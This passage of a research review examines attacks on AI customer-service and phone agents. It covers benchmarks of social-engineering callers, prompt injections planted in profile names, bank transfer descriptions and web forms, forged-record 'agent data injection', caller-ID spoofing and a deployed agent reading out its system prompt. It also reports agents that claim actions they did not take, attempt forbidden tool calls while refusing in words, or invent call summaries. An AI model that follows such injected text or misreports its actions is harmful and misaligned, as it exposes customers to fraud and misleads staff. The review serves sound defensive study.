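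| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4 → 0 | 20.8 → 0 | 24.4 → 12.4 | 17.6 → 13.2 | 54.4 → 44.8 |

Query-only access stopped every authentication bypass and privacy leak on all seven models. The agents never saw the records, so a caller could not get an agent to reveal them.

The other three goals depend less on seeing records. The attacker had valid login details and asked for things the agent could do. Privilege escalation became less common on every model but still reached 14.8% on Qwen2 Audio, and resource abuse stayed between 44.8% and 71.2%.

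Li and colleagues conclude that access controls reduce the risks to data, while risks from the agent's behaviour persist. However, data poisoning succeeded more often with access controls on five of the seven models. On GPT-4o the rate rose from 4.8 to 8.4%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro it doubled. The researchers describe the rates as similar under both kinds of access and do not discuss the increase. An agent that can't read the record may have less to check a caller's story against. The increase may also be due to chance, since GPT-4o's would amount to about two extra successes in 50 attempts. Resource abuse also rose by 6 to 11 percentage points on all three Gemini models.

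The published figures combine the bank, the IT desk and the dispatch office, so they can't show which was easiest to attack.

### Two oddities in the figures

Li and colleagues write that the highest rate of authentication bypass with direct access is 20.8%, but the highest in their main results table is 18.0%, for Qwen2 Audio. In that table, 20.8% is Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of privacy leakage. It is also Qwen2 Audio's rate of authentication bypass in a later test with a different attacker. This is probably a mix-up, and it makes little difference to the findings.

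The number of attempts is a bigger problem. If the attacker made 50 attempts at each goal, every rate should be a multiple of 2%, but only one of the 35 rates for direct access is. GPT-4o's bypass rate of 10.4%, for example, would mean 5.2 successful attempts. Almost all the rates would fit 500 attempts, so the researchers may have repeated the experiment ten times. But they don't describe any repetition, and GPT-4o's escalation rate of 9.5% doesn't fit 500 attempts either. They define some rates as shares of queries or interactions, which might explain the figures for leakage and resource abuse, but they define bypass and escalation as shares of attempts.

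This matters most for the zeros, because no successes in 50 attempts would still leave room for a true rate of several per cent.

### Human and synthetic callers

Li and colleagues also had three people attack the agents, with the same goals and the same limit of ten turns. On every model, the people passed identity checks more often than the synthetic callers, by 3 to 5 percentage points, with success rates of 13.6 to 22.0%. On the other four goals, neither kind of caller was consistently better.

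The researchers attribute this to people being better at improvising around identity questions. This is plausible, because callers have to react to the agent's questions during an identity check, whereas they can largely follow a plan in the other attacks. But agents may also have misheard correct guesses from the synthetic voices, as they misheard honest synthetic callers in the tests by Ray and colleagues.

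The human advantage was also not much larger than the differences between automated attackers. Against GPT-4o, authentication bypass succeeded in 10.4% of attempts in the main experiment, 12.8% when Grok-4.1 played the attacker, 13.2% when the original attacker could switch personas during the call, and 14.0% with human callers. There were only three human callers, so one persuasive talker could account for the gap. They attacked only agents with direct access to records, so the zeros for query-only access come entirely from synthetic callers.

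The attacker's persona changed success rates by only a few percentage points on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to the strict policies they gave the agents. Another possible reason is that the attacker's published instructions were to build rapport, create urgency and invoke authority whatever its persona. The impatient customer and the friendly manipulator may therefore have used much the same arguments.

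The gender of the synthetic voice mattered even less. Attacks in a female voice succeeded slightly more often in 31 of 35 comparisons, but the difference was never more than two percentage points, or one success in 50 attempts. The consistent direction hints at a small bias. The attacker's goal and what the agent could see and do probably had far more influence on the outcome, and these stayed the same when the voice changed.

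### Whether compliance means harm

The attack success rates in Aegis measure how often GPT-4o, reading a transcript, judged that the agent had complied with the attacker. Whether compliance is harmful depends on the attacker's goal. For resource abuse, the judge counted a success if the agent meaningfully engaged with a maths problem, a general knowledge question or a request for a joke. This would cost a business money at scale, but telling a joke doesn't endanger a customer's account, and the bank agent's published system prompt doesn't forbid it.

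The judge was to count privilege escalation when an agent went beyond "typical policy", but the bank's prompt sets no limit on credit increases. According to its description, the credit tool may also approve requests automatically in a red-team (attack testing) mode. Some escalations may therefore reflect a permissive tool. The rule for privacy leakage counts any disclosure of an address or email address, regardless of whose it is. Since the attacker had logged in with valid details, some of the leaks could have been the logged-in customer's own data.

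Other parts of the set-up probably made attacks easier. The system prompts prohibited all three agents from refusing to help or sending callers to another channel. The attacker's instructions listed the bank's internal functions, which an ordinary caller wouldn't know. These choices make Aegis a demanding test but its percentages a poor estimate of what would happen at a real bank.

A transcript can also misrepresent what the agent did. Agents sometimes announce changes they haven't made, but the opposite error may be more dangerous. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused a harmful request in words while attempting the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, this happened in 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals. A judge who read only the conversation would count these refusals as safe.

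Evidence from ordinary customer service supports this. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed to do what the customer wanted in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, about the same as the failure rate in the whole sample. A model judge that saw the tool calls and the customer's goal did much better. In a larger set where agents failed in 40% of conversations, they failed in only 20% of those the judge approved.

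Judges disagree even when they see the same material. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The attack success rates they reported ranged from 1.9 to 7.7%. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku according to a rule-based judge (40% against 24%), but less often according to a ChatGPT judge (36% against 64%). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to audit judges and found that those judging attacked models did only slightly better than chance on average.

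These three studies concern harmful text, and judging whether an agent read out a bank balance may be easier. But Li and colleagues report no comparison of their judge's verdicts with human ones, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

### A text-only test of customer-service agents

In December 2025, Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested direct prompt injection by customers who want something they are not entitled to, such as a waived fee. The test covers ten kinds of business, with ten attack messages for each. The messages fall into five families:

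- role play, such as claiming to be a manager
- obfuscation, which hides the request in encoded or oddly written text
- payload splitting, which breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join
- adversarial suffixes, which add pressure or stray text at the end
- instruction manipulation, which tells the model to disregard its rules

Payload splitting worked best, with a success rate of 26%, and instruction manipulation worked worst, at 10%. These rates are adjusted for differences between businesses, models and judges. The adjusted rates for the five models, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

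| Model | Success rate (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5 | 20.9–31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 16.1–26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 10.2–19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 5.7–12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5 | 3.9–10.7 |

GPT-5 resisted the attacks less well than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. The kind of business made an even bigger difference. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on the airline agent, 28% on the hotel agent, and between 13 and 17% on the bank, car dealer and shopping hotline agents.

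Zhang used two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were also among the models tested. The judges ranked the five families in nearly the same order. None of the agents had tools, so no attack could change an account. The judges rated how far an agent agreed with the customer, and a promise it could not keep still counted as a success. The system prompts told agents to follow company policy but did not spell it out. The airline agent could offer goodwill "only within caps", but its prompt gave no caps. Some of the airline's 56% may therefore be generous promises that no stated rule forbade.

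The benchmark has no speech, customer records or identity checks, and Zhang scored only the agent's first reply. Some of the attacks would be hard to speak, because obfuscation often relied on encoded strings or emoji, and payload splitting on typed fragments that resemble lines of code. A caller could instead spread a request over several turns, but a test of one reply can't measure whether that works.

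### Newer models under pressure

The most demanding test of 2026 models also uses text, but it avoids several of these weaknesses. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a retailer's customer-service agent 33 working tools, a database and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol played customers who wanted something the policy explicitly forbade, such as having a gift card sent to a new email address without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't see the policy, but it had a cover story and a series of tactics to try when the agent resisted.

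The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if the agent used a forbidden tool or left the database in the wrong state. Failures therefore include conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but then refused a legitimate request from the same customer. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. The worst of the six models, Mistral Large 3, failed in 48%.

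When the attacker had the same goals but no prepared tactics, failure rates were only 12 to 29%. They rose to 42 to 66% when the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation. Showing the agent its policy again just before the attack made no difference on the two models tested this way. These results suggest that a well-prepared story and an earlier legitimate request matter a great deal, whereas persona mattered little in Aegis. The attacks on each model came from only 17 scenarios, which the researchers varied by changing names and account details.

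Tests with speech give more encouraging results on prompt injection itself. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents, four of them speech-to-speech, on the card services line of a fictional bank. Each agent took 300 calls, about a third of which put pressure on it to break a rule. The judge saw the tool calls and their results as well as the conversation. In one scenario the caller spoke a prompt injection, and the agents resisted it in all 32 calls that the judge could grade. One other call had no verdict. The agents also refused in all 33 calls where the caller claimed a branch manager's authority to bypass the check.

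They were much worse at refusing without revealing information. When a caller who had failed the identity check tried to find out which detail was wrong, the agents kept it confidential in only 13 of 33 calls. A thief who learns that the name was right but the address was wrong only needs to find the correct address. Agents also gave in when callers insisted. The bank's policy required them to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, but when callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents followed the policy in only 1 of 33 calls.

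The speech-to-speech agents passed between 70 and 84% of the calls in which the caller applied pressure. Six cascaded agents, all using GPT-4.1 mini as their language model, passed between 58 and 81%, so the software around the model evidently matters. Neither design was clearly safer. The injection result comes from a single scenario, and one model judged the calls, with no human checking its verdicts. The researchers all work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform.

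In September 2026, the same company tested newer speech models in *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), running 4,200 calls to a utility company's billing line through fourteen systems, including GPT-Live 1, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice. The tools blocked access to accounts until the caller passed an identity check. Agents respected this restriction in 99.0% of calls but made the right account changes in only 54.8%. The callers were calm or angry, but none was an attacker, so the 99.0% doesn't measure resistance to fraud.

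Agents completed 38.7% of calls correctly in quiet conditions, but 8.6% with a television playing in the background. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's speech and answered it. An agent that can't tell which voice belongs to the caller might also act on an instruction from someone else in the room, though Meyer and colleagues did not test this.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the company's own safety tests for risks including harmful content, emotional reliance and scams, but gives no results for caller identity checks or prompt injection.

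### How realistic the callers are

All these tests depend on a language model playing the customer convincingly. In their utility test, Meyer and colleagues discarded 305 calls because the simulated caller departed from its instructions, for example by skipping a request or hanging up while waiting. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from four countries on text-based shopping tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

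Simulated customers also tend to be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which volunteered information and rarely showed impatience.

Simulated attackers may have a similar weakness, because their models are trained to be agreeable and avoid harm. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard some conversations because the model refused to play a manipulative customer. Success rates from simulated attackers could therefore understate what a determined person would achieve. Human callers did better on Aegis's identity checks, which fits this explanation, but there were only three callers, and none of these studies used people with experience of telephone fraud.

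## Security tests of names, caller numbers and account records

Attackers in the simulated call centres had to persuade the agent during a conversation, whereas text in a customer record reaches the model without one.

A field can mislead an agent by containing an instruction that the model follows, or by holding a false value, such as someone else's phone number.

Most of these tests used agents that communicate by text. The results apply fairly well to a phone agent that reads the same kind of field, but much less clearly when the caller has to say the name or number aloud.

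### An instruction in a profile name

*Bypassing LLM Supervisor Agents Through Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company Praetorian, describes a test of a client's customer-service system. One language model answered customers, and a second model, the supervisor, screened their chat messages for attacks. The supervisor consistently blocked attacks the testers typed into the chat. The testers then put an instruction in fields of their own user profile, such as the name. When the answering model retrieved the profile, it followed the instruction.

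The supervisor had checked only what the customer typed. In many such systems, software adds the profile to the prompt after this check, so the supervisor never receives the full prompt sent to the answering model. Praetorian explains that designers tend to trust profile data because their own system assembled it, even though customers can edit it.

Praetorian recommends that the supervisor inspect the complete prompt and that operators treat every field a customer can edit as untrusted. It also suggests checking the agent's reply before the customer sees it. Marking the boundaries of customer-written text and removing known attack patterns can help, though Praetorian calls these measures "not foolproof".

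The company doesn't name the client, give a success rate or say whether the client fixed the problem. It says it regularly finds similar weaknesses, but it sells this kind of testing. The case is good evidence that one working system had this weakness, but not of how common the weakness is.

A phone line could easily have the same gap, because platforms such as ElevenLabs and Retell AI can add stored customer data to the prompt before the caller speaks. A filter that reads only the transcript of Helen's call would not check the name she typed when she registered.

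### An instruction in a two-cent bank transfer

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on someone else's session, whereas in Praetorian's test the attacker and the customer were the same person. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a security company that tested the assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

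The testers sent €0.02 to the target's account and put the payload in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the description and the model followed the instruction in it. In a controlled demonstration, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank asking the customer to confirm their login. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions, so it would be far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email.

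Bunq already had filters. Vissers and Van hamme show a crude payload that a filter caught with high confidence, and a more careful one that was hard to tell from ordinary payment text when read on its own. The second became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account data. Bunq's system screened the text but did not sufficiently limit what a stranger's text could make the assistant do.

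Blue41 and bunq discussed several remedies:

- keeping transaction descriptions out of the prompt when the question doesn't require them
- separating data clearly from instructions
- restricting links in the assistant's replies
- monitoring for unusual replies

They then tested the measures bunq had adopted and found that these resolved the problem.

A voice agent that reads out recent payments would bring the same kind of text into its context. Checking the caller's identity wouldn't help, because the caller would be the real customer. Restricting links would matter less on a call, because the agent has no screen to show them on. Leaving out unnecessary descriptions would work equally well in both settings.

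### An instruction in a sales form

In July 2025 the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), it scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. It affected businesses that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public web form into sales records.

An attacker could enter an instruction in the form, which Salesforce would store as customer data. An agent that later worked on the record could follow the instruction and send confidential customer data to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that the attack also used an expired web domain.

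The agent could treat a form entry as an instruction, and no check reliably stopped the data from leaving. Salesforce addressed the second problem by limiting the agent to trusted web addresses and securing the expired domain, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, dates the change to 8 September 2025.

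This kind of fix works even when the model follows an injected instruction. But it doesn't stop an instruction that misuses a tool inside the business's own systems, such as one that changes a delivery address. Noma also advised customers to search their existing sales records for suspicious entries, because a payload can stay in a database until an agent reads it.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list another change, made in August 2025 to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Standard Agentforce actions such as updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password now require a person's confirmation. The notices don't mention ForcedLeak. This change helps only if the person confirming is honest, as with Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation in the AudioHijack tests.

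At the furniture shop, an instruction in the thief's own account affects Helen only if the agent's tools can access her order during the thief's call. To put text in Helen's record, the thief needs a field that outsiders can fill in, like the one in the bank transfer.

### How often injected instructions worked on a banking agent

These three disclosures showed that an attack was possible, but none measured how often it would succeed. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test on a simulated banking agent, run with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for testing agents. While working on a customer's request, the agent retrieved data containing an instruction to email the customer's personal details to the attacker.

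The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 16 banking tasks. For most models, about 20% of attacks succeeded. The rate for Llama-4, an open model from Meta, was 40%.

Success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Requests for only a password failed every time on five of the six models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attackers who asked for other personal data but no password succeeded 93% of the time, which is consistent with success on 15 of the 16 tasks.

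Some instructions asked for a password and one other detail. The models often sent the other detail, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-4 revealed the password. The count must have been three of the 16 tasks for GPT-3.5 Turbo and two for Llama-4. More models revealed the password when the instruction asked for it along with two other details.

The models had learned to protect passwords much better than other personal data. This gives a phone line only limited protection, because call centres often accept an address or a date of birth as proof of identity. An agent that leaks a customer's address may be giving a caller the information needed to pass its identity check.

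Alizadeh and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 48 banking tasks, including the original 16. The average success rate was about 15%. It was higher for tasks involving account information, authentication and security alerts than for transfers and payments.

The defences also appeared weaker on the larger set of tasks. On the 16 original tasks, two defences cut the attack success rate to zero: a classifier that scanned retrieved data for attacks, and a method that repeated the customer's request after every tool call. On all 48 tasks, no defence cut the rate to zero, and repeating the request was much less effective. A business that tested its agent on only a few kinds of call could easily overestimate how well its defences work.

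Newer models resist this kind of attack much better. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran AgentDojo's 935 injected instructions on an agent using GPT-5.2, and only about two (0.2%) succeeded. The comparison is rough because these attacks had different goals and covered other kinds of work besides banking. They were also published attacks that nobody had adapted to this agent, and the bunq case suggests that an attacker who adjusts the payload to the target may do better.

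### A forged record inside a real one

Choi and colleagues' main finding is that an attacker may not need an instruction. Their method, which they call agent data injection, succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks on the same GPT-5.2 agent that resisted nearly every injected instruction.

The method exploits the way software passes records to a language model. Records arrive as text, with punctuation separating field names from values and one record from the next. A conventional program parses this punctuation by exact rules, so it doesn't confuse the body of an email with the sender's name. A language model has to infer the structure from the text. If the body of an email imitates the layout of a second email, the model may treat the imitation as a separate email from whatever sender it names.

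Choi and colleagues formally distinguish instruction injection from agent data injection. The model receives instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and the attacker adds some text A to U. The model responds almost as if A were part of I when instruction injection works, and almost as if A were part of T when agent data injection works. In agent data injection, the agent continues the user's task but relies on facts supplied by the attacker.

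The researchers demonstrated the attack on several products:

- ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, named the wrong person as the sender of a message.
- Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) took an outsider's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended.
- Three web-browsing agents clicked on something other than what they intended, in one case a button that bought a product.

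OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Asking the user to confirm didn't reliably prevent the attacks, because the agent's explanation repeated the false information. For instance, a coding agent described the attacker's command as the maintainer's suggestion.

Choi and colleagues also gave records directly to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked simple questions about them, such as who wrote a comment. With records in JSON, a common format for exchanging data, the models gave the attacker's answer 31 to 43% of the time. With descriptions of web pages, they did so 33 to 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most resistant in the web tests, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer every time.

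### Why filters miss false data

Among other defences, Choi and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for injected instructions. It flagged 326 of the 935 instructions but none of the 108 data injection payloads, which resemble the ordinary data around them and contain no unusual instructions.

A different kind of filter checks whether the agent's actions match the user's request. The one the researchers tested allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but it correctly identified the injected data as the reason in only one of those 14 cases. This kind of filter detects when an agent has abandoned its task, but in these attacks the agent was still doing the task.

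Other defences stopped more attacks. One added an unpredictable code to the name of every genuine field so that an attacker couldn't imitate it. This lowered the attacks' success rate to 28.7%, and the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction in a total. A much stricter system tracked where each value came from and restricted how the agent could use it. This stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks.

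*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on the separation of data from instructions, on the grounds that this separation fails to detect attacks that manipulate the context and makes agents worse at responding appropriately to legitimate context.

A shop's customer record has the mix of fields that Choi and colleagues' attack exploits, since the shop's software sets the account status and customers write the delivery notes. The researchers did not test a voice agent.

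### How callers forge a number or name

A forged caller number is simpler than a forged record, because the phone system puts the false value in the genuine field. Unpredictable field names wouldn't help, because the model would read the record's structure correctly and still get the wrong number.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SIPConfusion* why caller IDs can be forged. When a call uses SIP, the internet calling protocol, the message that sets it up contains the caller's identity separately from the login details. The original protocol did not require the two to match, so calling software could supply a different identity. Later versions added ways for a trusted network to vouch for the caller, but many systems still support both old and new methods. Commercial services still sell calls with forged caller IDs.

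The set-up message can also include a display name, which is text meant for the recipient's screen. It resembles the sender's name on an email, which Alice, an AI safety company, describes as "an arbitrary value" that a connected language model also receives. In principle, a display name could mislead an agent by giving a false name or by containing an instruction.

In the United States, the receiving phone company often uses the caller's number to look up the name in a database, rather than getting the name from the caller's equipment. A thief who forges a customer's number might therefore appear under that customer's real name too. An agent that treated the name as a second piece of evidence would be counting the same false number twice.

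Like OpenAI, the voice agent platform LiveKit warns against relying on the caller's number. Its guide calls rules based on the number "a routing hint rather than secure authentication". Hamming AI's *Voice Agent Caller Identity Testing Checklist* describes a related mistake: the caller says a phone number aloud, the model finds a matching record, and the agent treats the match as verification. An attacker who knows the number can exploit this without forging caller ID.

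The checklist also recommends keeping full account details out of the prompt until the caller has passed the identity check.

### What a signed call shows

Phone companies have introduced a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make caller numbers harder to forge. The company where a call starts adds a cryptographic signature to the caller's number. The receiving company can then check that the originating company vouched for the number, according to ICT Innovations, a supplier of calling software.

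The signature carries one of three levels of assurance. At the highest level, the originating company knows the customer and confirms that the customer may use the number. At the middle level, the company knows the customer but can't confirm that the customer may use the number. At the lowest level, the company confirms only that the call entered its network from somewhere else. A valid signature at the lowest level is no evidence that the number is genuine, so an agent's software needs to check the level as well as the signature.

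Even the highest level applies to the number, not the person speaking. If someone picks up Helen's unlocked phone and calls the shop, the call can still carry a valid signature. The basic signature doesn't cover the caller's name either. It can also be lost when a call crosses an older network that can't carry it.

Wang and colleagues report that cost and complexity have largely confined STIR/SHAKEN to North American phone companies. A British furniture shop might receive few signed calls, so it would be impractical to reject every unsigned one. Signatures help spot suspicious calls, but they can't replace an identity check.

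### When two systems read the same call differently

Most phone systems try to stop a logged-in user from claiming someone else's identity. Wang and colleagues looked for ways around this check. A set-up message can state the caller's identity in several places, and some programs interpret unusual messages differently from others, so the server may approve the call based on one identity while the receiving phone displays another.

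The researchers built a tool that automatically generates unusual messages and tested it on six open-source servers and nine calling apps. Of the 54 possible server-app pairs, 47 (87%) were vulnerable. Of 16.2 million test messages, 8,442 produced a false identity, and an attacker needs only one of these.

The 87% figure includes pairs in which the researchers could forge text messages but not calls. For calls alone, the paper's detailed results list weaknesses in half of the pairs (27 of 54). This figure is more relevant to a phone agent, and it is still high. Neither figure measures how many businesses or calls are vulnerable, because the researchers weighted every pair equally regardless of how many people use it.

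Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses outside their own test network. Three desk phones from major manufacturers each accepted at least one kind of forged identity. Devices that screen calls at the edge of a network blocked only some of the forgeries. The problem was also widespread among seven public internet calling services. The researchers tested three large mobile companies only with text messages. All three rejected simple forgeries, but each accepted at least one of the unusual messages.

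The conference slides for *SIPConfusion* report that nine suppliers received the findings, eight confirmed them and six had fixed the flaws. In March 2026, Wang and Chen submitted draft guidance, *Mitigating SIP Identity Spoofing Caused by Semantic Ambiguities*, to the body that maintains the SIP standard. The *SIPConfusion* paper recommends that servers reject messages whose stated identities conflict with the login, and that they rewrite the identity before passing a call on.

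None of these tests involved an AI agent. The researchers counted a forgery as successful when the victim's app showed the call or message under the false identity. A voice agent's software reads the number from the set-up message or receives it from a phone provider, and the provider may have corrected it by then. The result for an agent would depend on whether its software uses the identity that the provider checked. Similarly, a signature protects the agent only if it covers the number the agent looks up.

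### From a typed field to a spoken name

Limited web searches found no public test that used a spoken name or a caller ID name to carry an instruction to a voice agent, though one may exist. The closest work found was Willie Zhang's *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference. Zhang built an open-source tool that makes real phone calls to voice agents, speaks attack scenarios in a synthetic voice and analyses transcripts of the replies. The abstract doesn't mention names or caller ID as a route for injection, and it gives no success rates.

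Without direct tests, the best way to judge the risk is to trace how the data reaches the model. If a customer types a name on a website and a phone agent later retrieves it, the name skips speech recognition and reaches the model as text, as the profile name did in Praetorian's test. The results from text agents apply most directly to this route, although the success rate would still depend on the model and the rest of the prompt. A stored name that contains a whole sentence may also be noticeable if the agent reads it out in the greeting, and a field that accepts only short names would leave little room for such a sentence.

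A name that the caller says aloud goes through more steps before the agent stores it. In a cascaded agent, speech recognition may mistranscribe it. Some agents then extract the name from the transcript and save it as a separate value, which could remove any words the caller added. If an instruction remains after both steps and the agent stores it, later prompts can include it as they would include typed text. Until then, it is ordinary direct injection, and it appears in the transcript, where a filter could catch it.

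Forged records should be harder to deliver by voice, because speech recognition usually produces words and ordinary punctuation, not the symbols that separate fields. But Choi and colleagues found that a forged record didn't have to match the real format exactly, so operators shouldn't count on speech recognition to block the attack. In a speech-to-speech agent, any effect on a stored record depends on what the model writes in its tool call.

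False values reach the agent intact much more easily than instructions do. For example, a thief who claims to be Helen Marsh only needs the agent to recognise the two words of her name.

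## Reports from deployed phone agents

Public reports about phone agents in real use are scarce, and most of them concern something other than an attack by a caller.

### An official warning about Retell AI

In November 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published vulnerability note VU#649739 about Retell AI. Kriplani (2025) writes in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08)* that voice agents built on Retell's platform have too many permissions and functions because the platform puts too few limits on them, a problem security specialists call excessive agency.

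In the attack Kriplani describes in the note, a fraudster uses the platform to build an agent, gives it some public information and instructions, and has it make large numbers of fake calls. The victims are the people who answer. This isn't prompt injection or a caller hijacking a phone agent, because the fraudster is the agent's operator and the model is following its operator's instructions. The fraudster's agent could ring Helen and pretend to be the furniture shop without contacting the shop's own agent.

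Kriplani recommends that developers restrict what agents can do and require human approval for high-risk tasks, which would still help against hostile callers. The note also mentions that attackers could extract data, but it describes no test, success rate or actual victim.

Keegan Parr reported the problem. CERT/CC notified Retell in August 2025 and four other vendors (Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI) in September. It had received no statement from any of them when it published its note, which lists all five vendors' status as "unknown". The note is therefore weak evidence of how well Retell's agents resist manipulation by callers, and even weaker evidence about the other four vendors' agents.

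### Test calls to live agents

Willie Zhang's talk at DEF CON 34 in August 2026 directly addressed attacks by callers. In the abstract, Zhang asks whether a caller can get an agent to read out its system prompt or disclose information about other callers, but answers neither question. Four days before the talk, Zhang's employer, the security firm ProCircular (2026), issued a press release with a headline promising a demonstration that prompt injection can compromise voice agents. The release doesn't name any agent tested or give a number of calls or a success rate. A brief web search found no published results and no code for the tool.

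The tool works from transcripts, so it could detect that an agent revealed something confidential, but not whether the agent changed an account. It also can't distinguish a real system prompt from a fabricated one, because only the operator has the original. Another talk on testing phone agents, *I Called Your AI Agent and It Told Me Everything*, is by Brian Cardinale, who created the TEAPOT testing method and VoiceGoat, a deliberately vulnerable practice agent.

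One company has published results from a live voice agent, though it reached the agent over the web, not by phone. CodeWall's *AI vs AI* describes a test in February and March 2026 of Jack, a careers adviser run by the London recruitment start-up Jack & Jill. CodeWall's automated hacking agent spoke to Jack in a synthetic voice for 28 exchanges. It began with ordinary questions, then tried to build rapport, and finally tried to extract Jack's system prompt and make Jack break its rules.

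According to CodeWall, Jack detected the injection attempts and refused to reveal anything. When the hacking agent claimed to be Donald Trump and the company's new owner and demanded candidate data, Jack played along with the story but didn't hand over the data. Jack was less reliable on facts, greeting a supposed journalist by an invented name and claiming to have read all their work.

The serious weaknesses were in the website. CodeWall's agent combined four ordinary software flaws, including a test login the developers had left on, to gain administrator rights over a company's account. Jack & Jill issued a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

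All these details come from CodeWall, and The Decoder notes that nobody has published an independent check. The reported refusals are a little more believable because CodeWall sells security testing, and a successful hijack would have been better publicity. But they are still weak evidence of safety. Even if all 28 exchanges had been separate injection attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 5% would have had about a one in four chance of failing all 28 times.

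### A system prompt read aloud

On 7 August 2026, an agent on a hotel's Japanese-language phone line read a condensed version of its system prompt to a caller in English for about 28 seconds. The text included rules such as never stating whether staff were available. The agent should have said a short sentence in Japanese to announce that it was transferring the caller to a member of staff. It then transferred the call normally.

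*Agent spoke its system prompt aloud to the caller* (andrew3, 2026), an operator's post on Retell AI's support forum, mentions no attack. A search of the line's call history for the same pattern found one case in 6,088 calls between 31 July and 8 August, and none in 9,735 calls over the preceding three weeks.

Retell checked the call against its own logs and attributed the leak to a rare failure by the model, GPT-4.1, to follow instructions. It acknowledged that its platform had no check to block replies that resembled the system prompt before they reached speech synthesis. Retell recommended using a fixed sentence to announce transfers, because the platform reads fixed text aloud without involving the model.

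That option wasn't available for the private message the agent gives staff when it hands over a call. On 8 August, the model was supposed to summarise a call in one or two sentences. Instead, it talked for 124 seconds, reciting a conversation four times. Part of the conversation was invented, including an assurance that day guests could use the pool. In the real call, the agent was making the transfer because it had found no answer to the caller's question. The caller waited on hold and then hung up.

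andrew3 later listed six more calls with similar problems from 9 and 10 August. Retell said an internal problem might be responsible and that it was preparing a fix. On 17 August, a further post in the thread reported that an agent had read its instructions to the person receiving a transfer, in one of 21 transfers that day. Retell replied that it was gradually releasing another improvement.

These posts are better evidence than most of the public record because they give times and call counts, and because Retell reviewed the first two failures and agreed that they happened. The root cause remained unconfirmed.

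In this leak, the model spoke its instructions to a caller, which is the reverse of prompt injection, where a model treats data as instructions. Both failures arise because the system prompt and the conversation reach the model as one sequence of text, and only the model's training keeps it from repeating the wrong part. The leak doesn't show that a caller could produce the same result deliberately, but operators should expect callers to hear anything in the prompt eventually.

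The hotel lost little because its prompt contained only rules of conduct. But ElevenLabs' sample set-up puts a customer's bank balance in the prompt before the call begins. An agent that made the same slip there could read the balance to someone who had not yet passed an identity check.

The invented summary may be the more worrying failure, because staff are likely to trust a message from their own company's system. If the model wrongly wrote that the caller had passed the identity check, the clerk might not repeat the check, which would create a security failure without any attacker. That did not happen in these calls.

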